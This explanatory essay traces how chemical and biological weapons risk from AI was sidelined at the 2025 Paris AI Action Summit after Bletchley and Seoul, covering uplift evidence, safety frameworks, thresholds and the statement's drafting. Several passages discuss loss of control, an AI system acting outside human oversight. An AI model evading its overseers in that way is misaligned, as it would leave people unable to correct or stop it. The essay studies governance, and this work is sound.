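# How chemical and biological weapons risk lost prominence at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

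## What the earlier summits had said about these weapons and left for Paris to do

France hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and continued with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. At those first two meetings, governments treated the risk that AI could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon as one of the gravest dangers of the technology. In Paris, the subject had almost no place in the main sessions or the closing statement.

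### How an AI system could help

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) went through the stages of making such a weapon one by one: planning, getting materials, doing laboratory work, producing enough of the agent and releasing it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led the 96 experts behind the report. A general chatbot can pull together scattered scientific knowledge and answer questions when work goes wrong. More specialised AI tools, which researchers developed to create medicines and proteins, can help a trained scientist with design. A novice might therefore manage to reproduce a known weapon, while an expert might make a worse one, or make a known one with less effort.

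A person with good advice would still struggle to get the materials and hands-on skill needed to make a weapon, and even some state programmes have failed at production or dispersal. Much of the relevant information was also in libraries and on the internet before chatbots existed. The added risk from AI therefore depends on uplift, the specialist term for how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools that person could use. The natural way to measure uplift is to give one group an AI model and another only the internet, and compare how far they get.

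By that standard, the evidence before Paris was thin, though growing. Bengio and his co-authors reported that a range of earlier models had given no significant improvement over plans people made with the internet alone. But evaluators rated plans from o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, above those of experts with doctorates 72% of the time, and OpenAI raised its estimate of the biological risk from "low" to "medium". This result is worrying, but it doesn't quite measure uplift, because it compares the model's plans with experts' plans and doesn't show how much better the same person does with the model than without it. OpenAI had not tested the model's usefulness to novices, and nobody had published a trial of novices doing real laboratory work with a model instructing them. Governments keep much of the remaining evidence classified.

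The summit documents also constantly use the terms "threshold" and "safety framework". A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), the programme of a discussion that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) helped to organise, defines it in much the same way. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. To take an invented example, a company's framework might say that it will test each new model for uplift to people without scientific training, and that if the uplift is substantial (the threshold), it will hold the model back until its safeguards work.

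### Misuse by people and loss of control

The term "AI safety" usually covered both chemical and biological misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm, and the quite different worry of loss of control, in which an AI system itself acts outside human oversight and nobody can stop it. Bengio and his co-authors described loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario and reported broad consensus that the AI of the time lacked the capabilities for it. Experts disagreed widely about how likely it was in the next several years.

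The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the first summit, at Bletchley, acknowledges that "AI safety" has no universally agreed definition and sets out two categories of risk for the summit to focus on, misuse and loss of control. Its first examples of misuse are biological and cyber attacks.

The remedies for weapons misuse and loss of control only partly overlap. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or limit who may use it, and a government can restrict access to materials, but these measures do little about a system that evades its own overseers. A person can also take one risk seriously and think the other fanciful. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended the summit, recalled that delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they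 could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. That objection is mostly to loss of control and has little bearing on whether a chatbot can help someone with a pathogen. But because both risks were grouped under "AI safety", a host who lost interest in that subject could remove the weapons from the agenda without arguing that the weapons risk was small.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

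On the first day at Bletchley, delegates split into eight roundtables. The first listed, chaired by François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, dealt with misuse, including risks to biosecurity. According to the urgently worded summary in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the best systems of the day, GPT-4 and its equivalents, made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. Participants expected the risk to grow as models improved and spread. The British government published the roundtable summaries as chair of the summit, not as its own policy.

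In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union wrote that they were especially concerned about risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that serious or even catastrophic harm was possible. The declaration does not mention any weapons. According to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK Government, 2023), participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, but some argued that AI's wider effects on democracy and equality were just as urgent.

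Explicit language came six months later, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with the "development, production, acquisition or use of chemical or biological weapons", or with their means of delivery. They tied the point to existing law, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which ban these weapons. In the next paragraph, they separately recognised models that evade human oversight as another possible severe risk.

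Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed this statement, including France, the United States, the United Kingdom and India. China did not, although it had joined the Bletchley Declaration and sent representatives to Seoul. When France hosted the Paris summit, it had therefore already signed the most specific statement on these weapons that the series had produced.

### What Paris inherited

The earlier summits left three pieces of work with a Paris deadline, and each had a different owner.

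The earlier summits left the full scientific report to be finished before Paris. Governments at Bletchley had agreed to support an independent review of the state of the science, and the British government commissioned Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in time for Seoul, where ministers wrote that they "look forward to the final publication" of the report "ahead of the AI Action Summit in France". Bengio's team finished writing it on 5 December 2024 and published it in January 2025, in time for the summit. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD had nominated members to its advisory panel. In a joint foreword, ministers from France and Britain said the report laid the foundation for important discussions in Paris. In a section on biological and chemical attacks, Bengio and his co-authors wrote that biological weapon risks had taken "centre stage" at AI safety summits.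 The report made no policy recommendations, so governments still had to decide how to respond to its findings.

Work on the report also continued after the summit. A shorter update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) in October again covered biological risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capability. It dropped subjects such as copyright and environmental effects but kept biological and chemical risks.

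The second piece left for Paris was the companies' safety frameworks. On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to show how they had met the commitments, and each was to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by "the upcoming AI Summit in France". Each framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how the company had chosen them, and give specific examples. It also had to describe the company's safeguards and the steps it would take on reaching a threshold. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

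The commitments give companies considerable discretion. Companies may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use it, as long as someone can assess whether a model has crossed them. They may withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit, though they should still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The commitments do not mention chemical or biological weapons, so a company could plausibly comply with their wording while writing very little about biology. Their closest provision requires thresholds to be consistent with the international agreements to which a company's home government belongs.

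Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The British government updated the official list as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Shared thresholds were the third piece and the only one that governments had to produce themselves. Companies can set different thresholds, and a government may think all of them too lax. In the Seoul statement, ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the Paris summit. *New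 commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, a UK Government press release of the same day, announced that nations would "work together on thresholds for severe AI risks", with biological and chemical weapons as the example. The release sounds much firmer than the statement, which set out only plans and an ambition.

CFG's *Policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, a think-tank paper published before the Paris summit, listed both the thresholds and the company frameworks among governance challenges that still lacked action or coordination. On 7 February 2025, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, held a discussion near Paris about thresholds. The first panel was titled "Why (or why not) thresholds?", which suggests that whether thresholds were useful at all was still open to debate nine months after Seoul.

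None of these texts obliged France to put the work on the summit's programme. The ministers and companies had used the summit as a deadline, though many of them plainly expected it to be more than that. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, looked forward to discussing his company's framework alongside others at the French summit.

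### Measuring prominence

The claim that a subject lost prominence is easier to make than to support. Five things can be checked, and some are stronger evidence than others.

The hosts choose a summit's title and tracks, so both can indicate their priorities. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" on two kinds of risk, while France held an "AI Action Summit". The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a note for EU ambassadors, lists five topics for the French summit: public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Weapons could have fitted under trust or governance, so the broader list only hints that they had lost prominence.

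A weapons discussion in the main programme is better evidence that a summit gave the subject a place than one at a side event, which shows only that somebody cared about it. The Bletchley programme, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists misuse first among the roundtable subjects. The fair comparison in Paris is with the main programme of plenaries and track sessions that the French organisers ran on 10 and 11 February. The organisers recognised official side events, such as the threshold discussion, but other bodies ran them, and they had no part in the closing statement.

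The Bletchley Declaration included concerns about severe misuse and biotechnology but did not mention chemical or biological weapons. The Seoul Ministerial Statement did mention them, so their absence from the Paris statement is a retreat from Seoul. Whether Paris also fell below Bletchley depends on whether its statement includes any concern about severe misuse or biotechnology.

Whether the work left by earlier summits was completed is a stricter test, although different people were responsible for different parts of it. Bengio's team had published its report before the summit opened. Companies could decide whether to publish frameworks regardless of what France did. The shared thresholds required governments to act together, so progress on them is the best measure of the summit process.

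Reporters quote leaders' speeches most, but speeches are the least dependable measure. Leaders are also speaking to audiences at home, and when they mention "safety" they may mean loss of control, regulation or something else.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgment of Paris drew on several of these signs: presentations in hotels away from the venue, discussion of Bengio's report in what he called a back room, the opening address, and a statement with only a cursory reference to the Bletchley aims. His account is useful because he was there, but he wrote as one of the AI safety researchers who had expected France to respect the Bletchley process. A delegate who came for the investment announcements might have remembered the summit differently.

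### Moved, continued or weakened

If chemical and biological weapons did lose prominence at the Paris summit, there are three possible explanations of where discussion of them moved, and they differ mainly in their dates.

Concern about these weapons may have moved to another venue. That venue would have to have taken over a task from the summit, and there should be evidence that it did, such as a different international body taking up the Seoul ambition and starting to draft common thresholds after February 2025. Work on biological risk that merely came after Paris would not be sufficient evidence.

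Work on chemical and biological weapons risk may instead have continued in a venue that was already doing it before Paris. Such work can seem to have moved there from the summits, because it becomes more noticeable once a summit stops addressing the risk. The British government had launched its safety institute at Bletchley, and companies had started publishing safety policies by the autumn of 2023. Later work by either is evidence of a move only if it can be linked to a task the summits abandoned.

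Or the concern may have weakened, with governments or companies giving the risk less priority, loosening their rules, or leaving a task undone with nobody to take it over. Silence in a summit statement is poor evidence of this by itself, because officials may keep working on a subject their leaders have stopped mentioning. A lapsed deadline that nobody replaced is much stronger evidence.

The answer may differ from task to task. A government laboratory could keep testing throughout the period while the plan for shared international thresholds lapsed without notice.

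## How the French organisers set the agenda

The French organisers settled much of the agenda in 2024. Early that year President Emmanuel Macron asked Anne Bouverot, an engineer with a doctorate in AI who had once run the mobile phone operators' trade body, to lead the preparations as his special envoy. By July she was in Washington, describing an "AI Action Summit" with tracks on public-interest AI and the future of work. The American presidential election was almost four months away, and she said nobody knew how it would turn out. Much of the agenda therefore predates the second Trump administration, and the reasons for what it left out lie mostly in France.

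### The change of name

South Korea had already dropped "Safety" from the British summit's title, but ministers in Seoul still explicitly named chemical and biological weapons. France's reasons for choosing a new title are therefore more informative than the change itself.

Bouverot explained the summit's title on the Washington AI Network (2024), a podcast for Washington officials and AI specialists. She said safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from being "on the front foot". She also wanted "action" in the title because, after two summits, the public should see that governments weren't meeting for the sake of it. The word "action" didn't exclude any subject, since a government can act on pathogens as well as on jobs. But her objection to "safety" treated attention to risk as a handicap in itself, and she made no exception for the risks that the earlier summits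 had ranked highest.

Later in the same interview she asked what a summit about frontier models, or about red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), would mean "for citizens around the world". She preferred to talk about detecting cancers, changing education and limiting the effects of climate change. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets "action" as the adoption of AI. That interpretation fits Bouverot's own examples, which are all uses of the technology. In July 2024, seven months before the summit, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), another think tank, had already written that France had "deprioritized" the risks of misuse and loss of control that Britain had put first.

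### Five tracks, with safety inside one of them

The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' official page, *AI Action Summit*, lists three objectives for the event: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI, less environmental damage, and effective and inclusive global governance. Preventing severe misuse is not among them. The organisers divided the work into five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Each track had an envoy and a contact group that met regularly from the summer of 2024. More than 700 people took part in these groups, guided by a steering committee from some 40 countries and international institutions.

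The organisers put safety, the subject of the first summit, in the trust track, led by the envoy Guillaume Poupard. Safety thus formally remained on the agenda, in one of the Paris summit's five tracks. *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, says the track aimed to strengthen trust by starting from what scientists agree on about safety and security. In *From Safety To Action*, a commentary written just before the summit, Hugo Neuillé (2025) judged that the trust track continued the Bletchley and Seoul discussions but was no longer the event's central pillar.

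The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, which the French presidency issued for the week of 6 to 11 February, gives the fullest account of the track's purpose. In it the organisers promised three kinds of public good: science, solutions and standards. They credited Bletchley with starting the scientific consensus, evidently meaning the work that became Bengio's report. The remaining tasks were to develop open technical tools that anyone could use and to work on common standards, so that countries would converge on high levels of safety and security.

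The kit lists the risks the track would cover, including the effects of AI on cybersecurity, the manipulation of information, ethics and discrimination. It also includes work on "identifying and controlling the serious risks that could result from malicious use". It does not mention chemical or biological weapons, and it uses the word "nuclear" only in connection with electricity. Read generously, "serious risks" from malicious use could include weapons, and a diplomat could have cited the phrase to raise them in Paris. But French officials had the Seoul statement's precise wording available and used something vaguer.

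The kit presents biology as a source of new therapies, treatments for incurable diseases and progress against cancer. In an interview shortly before the summit, Bouverot cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as proof of what large public databases make possible, and said the world needed more such databases. She was right about AlphaFold's value to medicine, but specialised biological tools can also help design a weapon, as Bengio's report had warned. The organisers presented only the medical uses.

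The most important promise for the unfinished work from Seoul was to "take stock of existing voluntary safety and security commitments" by leading AI companies. Bouverot had also said in July 2024 that there would be no further voluntary commitments, but a review of those already made. The companies' safety frameworks were due by the summit, so a serious review could have compared each one with the company's promise and recorded which companies had delivered. The kit doesn't specify who would carry out the review, what criteria they would use, or whether anyone would publish the results. In the Paris statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, participants only "note" the commitments.

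### Parallel sessions, a co-chair and a business day

The sessions ran at the same time. Bletchley had also split its delegates among roundtables, so parallel sessions alone are not a sign of neglect, but they make the choice of tracks more important. A minister who came for jobs or energy could spend all of 10 February at the Grand Palais, the exhibition hall that housed the summit, without hearing about severe risk. The organisers announced a first day of talks and round tables "focused largely on solutions offered by artificial intelligence", followed on 11 February by a plenary session for heads of state and government.

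India co-chaired the summit. According to the AI Action Summit's press kit, it sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and it co-chaired the group on governance. Its role strengthened the French argument that AI diplomacy had involved too few countries. There is no sign that India asked for weapons to be left out. It had signed the Seoul statement that mentioned them, and Bouverot was using the summit's new title months before the French announced India as co-chair in January 2025.

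On the day of the leaders' plenary, companies and investors met at Station F, a large start-up campus across the city, to show products and discuss finance. *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a memo published three months later by the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, puts attendance at 4,200 and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the companies. It also reports that 28 heads of state and government and 500 representatives of civil society organisations came to the summit. Side events that day included a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity specialists were to rehearse crises involving AI systems. The programme in the press kit lists no similar exercise for a biological or chemical emergency.

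### Weapons and the "science fiction" objection

Shortly before the summit, Bouverot said of AI systems escaping human control, "There's no evidence of that risk today." Her remark was not about weapons, and the Paris agenda did not mention loss of control. She thought Bletchley had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, in "a bit of a science fiction moment", and that the debate had since moved on. In the press kit she promised a shift "from science fiction to reality". The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) records that she spoke of science fiction again on 5 February, before the foreign affairs committee of the French lower house.

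For the AI systems of the time, this claim was close to the consensus in Bengio's report, but it did not address the weapons risk. The bundling explanation is that the organisers dropped that risk anyway because it was grouped with talk of machines taking over under the heading "AI safety".

None of the French documents gives this as the reason, so the explanation can only be judged by how well it fits what officials said and did. Some of the evidence fits well. Bouverot argued against concerns about loss of control, but never argued in her interviews or before the committee that the weapons risk was small. At the same hearing Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, divided opinion on AI between techno-optimists and alarmists who stress potentially existential risks. He offered this as a simplification, but it leaves no obvious place, except among the alarmists, for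 someone who expects AI to be useful and also worries about nerve agents. The Carnegie analysts, who were outside observers, also described misuse and loss of control as a single set of risks that France had given lower priority.

Two other facts fit badly with the idea that weapons were dropped only because misuse and loss of control came as a package. First, the French organisers kept part of the misuse category. The British introduction to Bletchley had listed biological and cyber attacks together as its first examples of misuse. The French dropped the biological risk but kept the cyber risk, giving it a place in the trust track and a crisis exercise, so they could clearly distinguish misuse from loss of control. Second, in an article dated 14 February 2025, Bouverot (2025) still listed loss of control among the concerns that AI raises, together with concentrations of power, jobs and the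 environment. It is odd that loss of control outlasted weapons if weapons disappeared merely by association with it.

Bouverot's 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network suggests a simpler reason. Asked whether governments would publish the results of their tests on AI models, she said that tests of privacy, speed or ability in a given language should be public. National security testing was something that "each country will want to keep", and she understood why. Tests for weapons uplift naturally belong in that second group, and an official who accepts that they will be secret has little reason to raise the subject before more than a thousand guests. Cybersecurity is partly secret too, but ordinary companies suffer attacks and buy defences, which a summit can discuss publicly.

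She also argued that chatbots were not critical systems and that governments should look at how particular industries, such as airlines, use them. This approach is sensible for regulating an airline, but it misses somebody who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a toxin, because that person isn't part of an industry or following an approved procedure.

Bundling the weapons risk under "Safety" probably helps explain why it lost its heading when that word left the title. Bundling is a much weaker explanation for why the risk went unnamed in a track that still covered malicious use. Secrecy and a preference for subjects that ordinary citizens would recognise seem at least as likely to explain that omission, though these are also inferences, drawn from remarks Bouverot made about other things.

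Bouverot said that she wanted the summit to work from whatever level of scientific consensus existed. By that standard, the weapons risk had a fair claim to a place. Bengio's report had incomplete evidence on biological weapons, but that evidence included some tests of models, while on loss of control the report had mostly a scenario. An organiser who ranked risks by evidence would have kept the weapons risk and cut loss of control, but the summit's press kit mentions no session on either in the main programme.

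French legislators did not press her to do otherwise. Nobody mentioned chemical or biological weapons in a two-hour committee hearing. Committee members asked about energy, dockworkers' jobs, sexist software, child abuse images and whether a French model called Bloom still existed. One raised terrorism and organised crime, and received an answer about information manipulation and cybersecurity. Another asked whether an ethics commission might limit the use of AI in armaments.

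### The case for a broader agenda

Bouverot described the change as broadening the conversation, which some critics of the Bletchley summit had wanted. In a speech in London on the summit's opening day, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asked whether it was not existential for an elderly patient if a faulty algorithm threw him off his health plan. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford who attended the summit, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thought talk of existential risk drowned out other concerns and gave policymakers little they could act on.

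Their objection has merit, since algorithms were already affecting people's benefits, jobs and treatment by the police, and ministers have limited time. But it applies less well to weapons than to existential risk, which Bletchley had grouped together. Mitchell's complaint that policymakers can do little with existential warnings is hard to extend to weapons, because governments already have two treaties, export controls and public health agencies to deal with them, and testing models for weapons risks is a fairly ordinary technical job. Harris's point about attention does apply to weapons, since time spent discussing nerve agents can't be spent on health insurance. That is a reason to make room for both subjects, which a programme with five tracks could have done.

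The organisers' argument about access is stronger. Bouverot said that representatives of countries, companies and civil society everywhere she went gave her a "very loud and clear message" that they wanted computing power, data and practical training. The organisers noted that only seven countries took part in all the major international initiatives on AI, while 119 took part in none. A summit about the most advanced American models would have concerned products that those 119 governments could neither build nor inspect. Even Bengio, who thought that governments were underestimating the dangers, said he "completely" embraced the French aim of spreading the benefits.

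The French also thought there were already enough pledges. Bouverot wanted to streamline companies' existing commitments and make them consistent with one another and with existing law. In the longer run, she proposed turning the commitments into technical standards and having companies publish how well they met them. When the host of the Washington podcast said that a voluntary commitment basically means nobody is checking, she agreed. Her plan was better on its merits than collecting a third round of signatures, but standards take years to write, and the only checking the summit itself could offer was the review promised in the press kit.

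Markus Anderljung, director of policy and research at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, started from nearly the same premise but came to a more demanding conclusion. He said commitments without follow-up might be "just empty words", so the summit should strengthen ways of holding companies to them. He wanted more Chinese signatories, since Zhipu was then the only one, and suggested that countries receiving help with access should promise in return to follow good safety practice. His proposal suggests that France did not have to choose between inclusion and safety, since nothing in the five tracks prevented such a deal.

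Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was among those who thought safety had "been downgraded". To him, it looked like a signal that France wanted to move ahead quickly without burdening companies. Bengio argued that if the harm could be enormous, governments should take precautions before scientists agree.

Both men were mainly concerned with systems that might escape human control. So was the commentary for RUSI, which accused Paris of "boosterism" in the face of a future with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. The organisers dismissed loss of control as a concern and their best-known critics defended it, but hardly anyone on either side spoke up for the narrower and better-tested claim about chemical and biological weapons. People who cared about safety did some of the bundling,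 so if it did harm the subject, they were partly responsible.

### The industrial motive

French officials stated their economic aims openly. Bouverot told the Assemblée nationale committee that the summit had "un objectif économique clair" (a clear economic objective), to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. The press kit gives four pages to France's start-ups, laboratories and cheap nuclear electricity, and one page to the whole trust track. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs wrote in its May 2025 memo that France had sought to widen the subject "beyond the risks", and reported more than 109 billion euros of investment in French AI infrastructure and deployment.

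The largest item in the 109 billion euros of investment was 50 billion from MGX, an investor from the United Arab Emirates, for a campus and a data centre of up to one gigawatt. Amazon added 6 billion. The ministry's breakdown also includes sums for Europe as a whole, so it doesn't show where the rest of the 109 billion came from. France had a clear interest in hosting a summit that appealed to investors.

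France also had a national company to protect. Mistral, founded by French researchers who had worked for American firms, was by then worth more than six billion dollars. It had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety framework. Neuillé recounts that during negotiations over the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the technology, France joined Germany and Italy in trying to loosen the text, arguing that strict rules could be lethal for Mistral and other promising European firms. France eventually voted for the law after pressing for amendments. The first provisions came into force on 2 February 2025, eight days before the summit opened. Agence Europe headlined an article about the summit *At Paris AI Summit, France calls on EU to “simplify procedures”*.

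Russell and Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, inferred from these facts that the organisers played down severe risks to serve French companies. Miotti said the French seemed to be turning a safety summit into an industry fair. The economic aim, the lobbying and the investments are all on record, but no published document confirms the motive. Some evidence counts against the crudest version of their claim. France had issued a joint declaration with China in May 2024 that addressed safety and existential risks, and a week before the summit it announced INESIA, its equivalent of an AI safety institute. The ministry's memo, written after the summit, still lists anticipating "the most extreme risks" among the tasks of trustworthy AI.

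France's support for open-source AI is one plausible reason the organisers gave weapons risk less prominence. Bouverot told the committee that France was betting on open source, meaning models that anyone can download, run and alter. A company that offers a model only through its own website can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users and withdraw the model if it gives too much help with making a toxin. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do none of this. A shared international threshold for biological uplift, of the kind ministers had sketched in Seoul, would therefore have restricted open models most, and France hoped to build its industry on them.

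No French official is on record as making that calculation, and the organisers may never have thought about it. The tension was still evident at the hearing. Benoît Tabaka, Google's head of public policy in France, told the committee that the company had decided against releasing Gemini, its most powerful model, as open source so that it could control how people used it, but no deputy asked Bouverot how France would manage without that control.

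## What the Paris statement said and left out

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the French presidency issued on 11 February, reflects France's preference for open models. In its first paragraph, the signatories based their work on science, policy standards and "solutions", with a focus on open AI models. The statement has six numbered paragraphs and about 800 words. It mentions no chemical, biological or other weapon, and the word "risks" appears once.

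### Six paragraphs and one risk

The statement's first two paragraphs are mostly about inclusion: closing digital divides, helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, and keeping the field diverse. The third lists six priorities. One is to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and it is the only one that mentions safety or security. The other five are to widen access to AI, encourage innovation without letting markets become concentrated, shape AI's effects on jobs, make it sustainable, and coordinate its governance internationally.

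The statement then lists three actions. The first was a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, had founded to support shared data, models and other resources. The second was a discussion of AI's energy use, which led to an observatory with the International Energy Agency. The third was a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. The only hint of safety testing in the three actions is the word "audit", fourth in a list of eight things the platform would support.

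In the fourth paragraph, on governance, signatories called for "a global reflection" on safety, sustainable development, gender equality, linguistic diversity, intellectual property and several other subjects. They also repeated a commitment to set up a UN scientific panel on AI. They did not mention Bengio's report, published the month before.

The fifth paragraph, on "Trust and Safety", is three sentences long. In the first, signatories said that the benefits of AI depend on progress in both. In the second, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, but only noted the voluntary commitments made there. In the third, they promised to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing the only risk named in the paragraph, the risk to "information integrity", which roughly means whether people can rely on what they read and see.

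Reporters Without Borders welcomed that reference in its *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, but complained that no concrete measures came with it. The group also noted that the 2024 declaration had not contained the concept. The drafters were evidently willing to name a particular danger, and even to add a new one, so a general reluctance to be specific doesn't explain why they left out chemical and biological weapons.

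The signatories also expressed no concern about severe misuse or biotechnology, though governments had done so at Bletchley. The Paris text is therefore a major retreat from both earlier summits.

The statement also left out the shared thresholds. Transformer's *Leaked*, an article in a newsletter on AI policy, says discussion of thresholds is "entirely absent" from the text, which also has no roadmap for developing them later. The signatories did not report on the proposals that Seoul's ministers had hoped to have ready, or set a new date for them. The sixth paragraph lists four forthcoming meetings, beginning with a summit in Kigali, at which signatories would "follow up on our commitments", but those commitments did not include thresholds.

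### What the drafts prove

Much of the drafting can be reconstructed from European Union papers, because the European Commission needed the member states' permission to endorse the text on the Union's behalf. According to the Council of the European Union, where their governments meet, the Commission showed drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited written comments. On 4 February it submitted a "final version", revised in light of their comments.

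The Council of the European Union sent out its *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 5 February and gave each government until noon the next day to answer "YES or NO". It extended the deadline twice. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every delegation had voted in favour by 19:09 on 6 February. Only Italy attached a statement, explaining that it wanted to know more about the public interest platform before joining. No EU government formally objected to the statement's omission of weapons or thresholds, though a yes-or-no vote on a finished text gave them little opportunity to do so.

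Transformer obtained a draft dated 30 January from several sources and published it in full. The paragraph on trust and safety is word for word the same in that draft, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which officials circulated on 7 February, and in the final version.

The three texts differ only slightly. In the draft of 30 January, signatories took note of discussions in international forums on AI governance. In the Council's text, they had instead "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The final statement has the January sentence again. Either someone restored it in the last few days, or the French organisers were working from a slightly different version than the Council's. The organisers also filled in the number of countries taking part, which both earlier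 texts give as "XX". The final version has two footnotes that the Council's text lacks, one of them listing the platform's founders. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* calls the final statement "identical to the leaked draft", which is slightly exaggerated but correct about everything that matters here.

The weapons were therefore missing from the text at least eleven days before the summit opened, so neither what leaders said there nor a last-minute dispute over signatures can have caused the omission. Haste is also a poor explanation. According to the Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024), the Commission showed member states the drafts for Seoul at a single meeting on 8 May 2024 and submitted final versions five days later. Even on that schedule, the Seoul ministers' statement named chemical and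 biological weapons. EU officials discussed the Paris statement at three meetings.

The papers don't show who left the weapons out, or when. The Council recorded the dates of the January drafts but not their wording, and it did not publish the comments that governments sent in. An early version may have had a sentence on severe misuse that somebody later removed. It seems more likely that the French began without one, since the press kit doesn't mention these weapons. The draft of 14 January would be especially useful because President Trump took office on 20 January. If that draft already omitted the weapons, demands from the new American administration could not explain the omission. The leaked draft can't rule out such demands because it dates from ten days after the inauguration.

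### The footnote on civil use

A footnote to the word "Statement" in the title says that the text "relates to civil applications and use of AI only", in line with the approach of previous summits. The French version, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), is firmer and uses "exclusivement" (exclusively). On a quick reading, the footnote seems to explain the omission by placing weapons of any kind outside the statement's scope.

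But whether a use of AI is civil or military depends on who uses the system and for what purpose. An army's use of AI to choose targets is military. A cult member who asks a commercial chatbot for help with a toxin is misusing a civil product sold by a civil company. The second case was a concern at the earlier summits, and the footnote doesn't exclude it.

The appeal to previous summits weakens the explanation. Neither the ministers' statement from the AI Seoul Summit nor the UK Government's introduction to Bletchley has a civil-use clause, and both treat biological misuse by non-state actors as a danger.

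The footnote may still be a fair description of the summits' usual practice. UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety*, a column from August 2023, predicted that military matters would be off the Bletchley agenda if China attended, which it did. The column was a forecast, so it doesn't show what the hosts decided. Even if both earlier summits did keep to civil AI, they still discussed biological and chemical misuse at length, and France could have done the same.

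The statement's other omissions also suggest that the civil-use note does not explain the absence of weapons. The statement does not mention cyberattacks, severe misuse or thresholds, none of which is a specifically military subject, and the French organisers had put cybersecurity in the trust track. The fourth paragraph does include respect for humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in armed conflict. The leaked draft, as Transformer printed it, has no footnotes. If the civil-use note was added after 30 January, the weapons were already missing from the text.

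Its likeliest purpose was to keep armies' use of AI out of a document that France wanted many governments to sign.

### A separate declaration on autonomous weapons

France addressed military AI at a separate event on the afternoon of 10 February. Its defence ministry held "Military Talks" at the École Militaire, and a group of governments endorsed a Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems. This declaration deals with a different problem from the concern raised in Seoul about chemical and biological weapons, though the two are easy to confuse.

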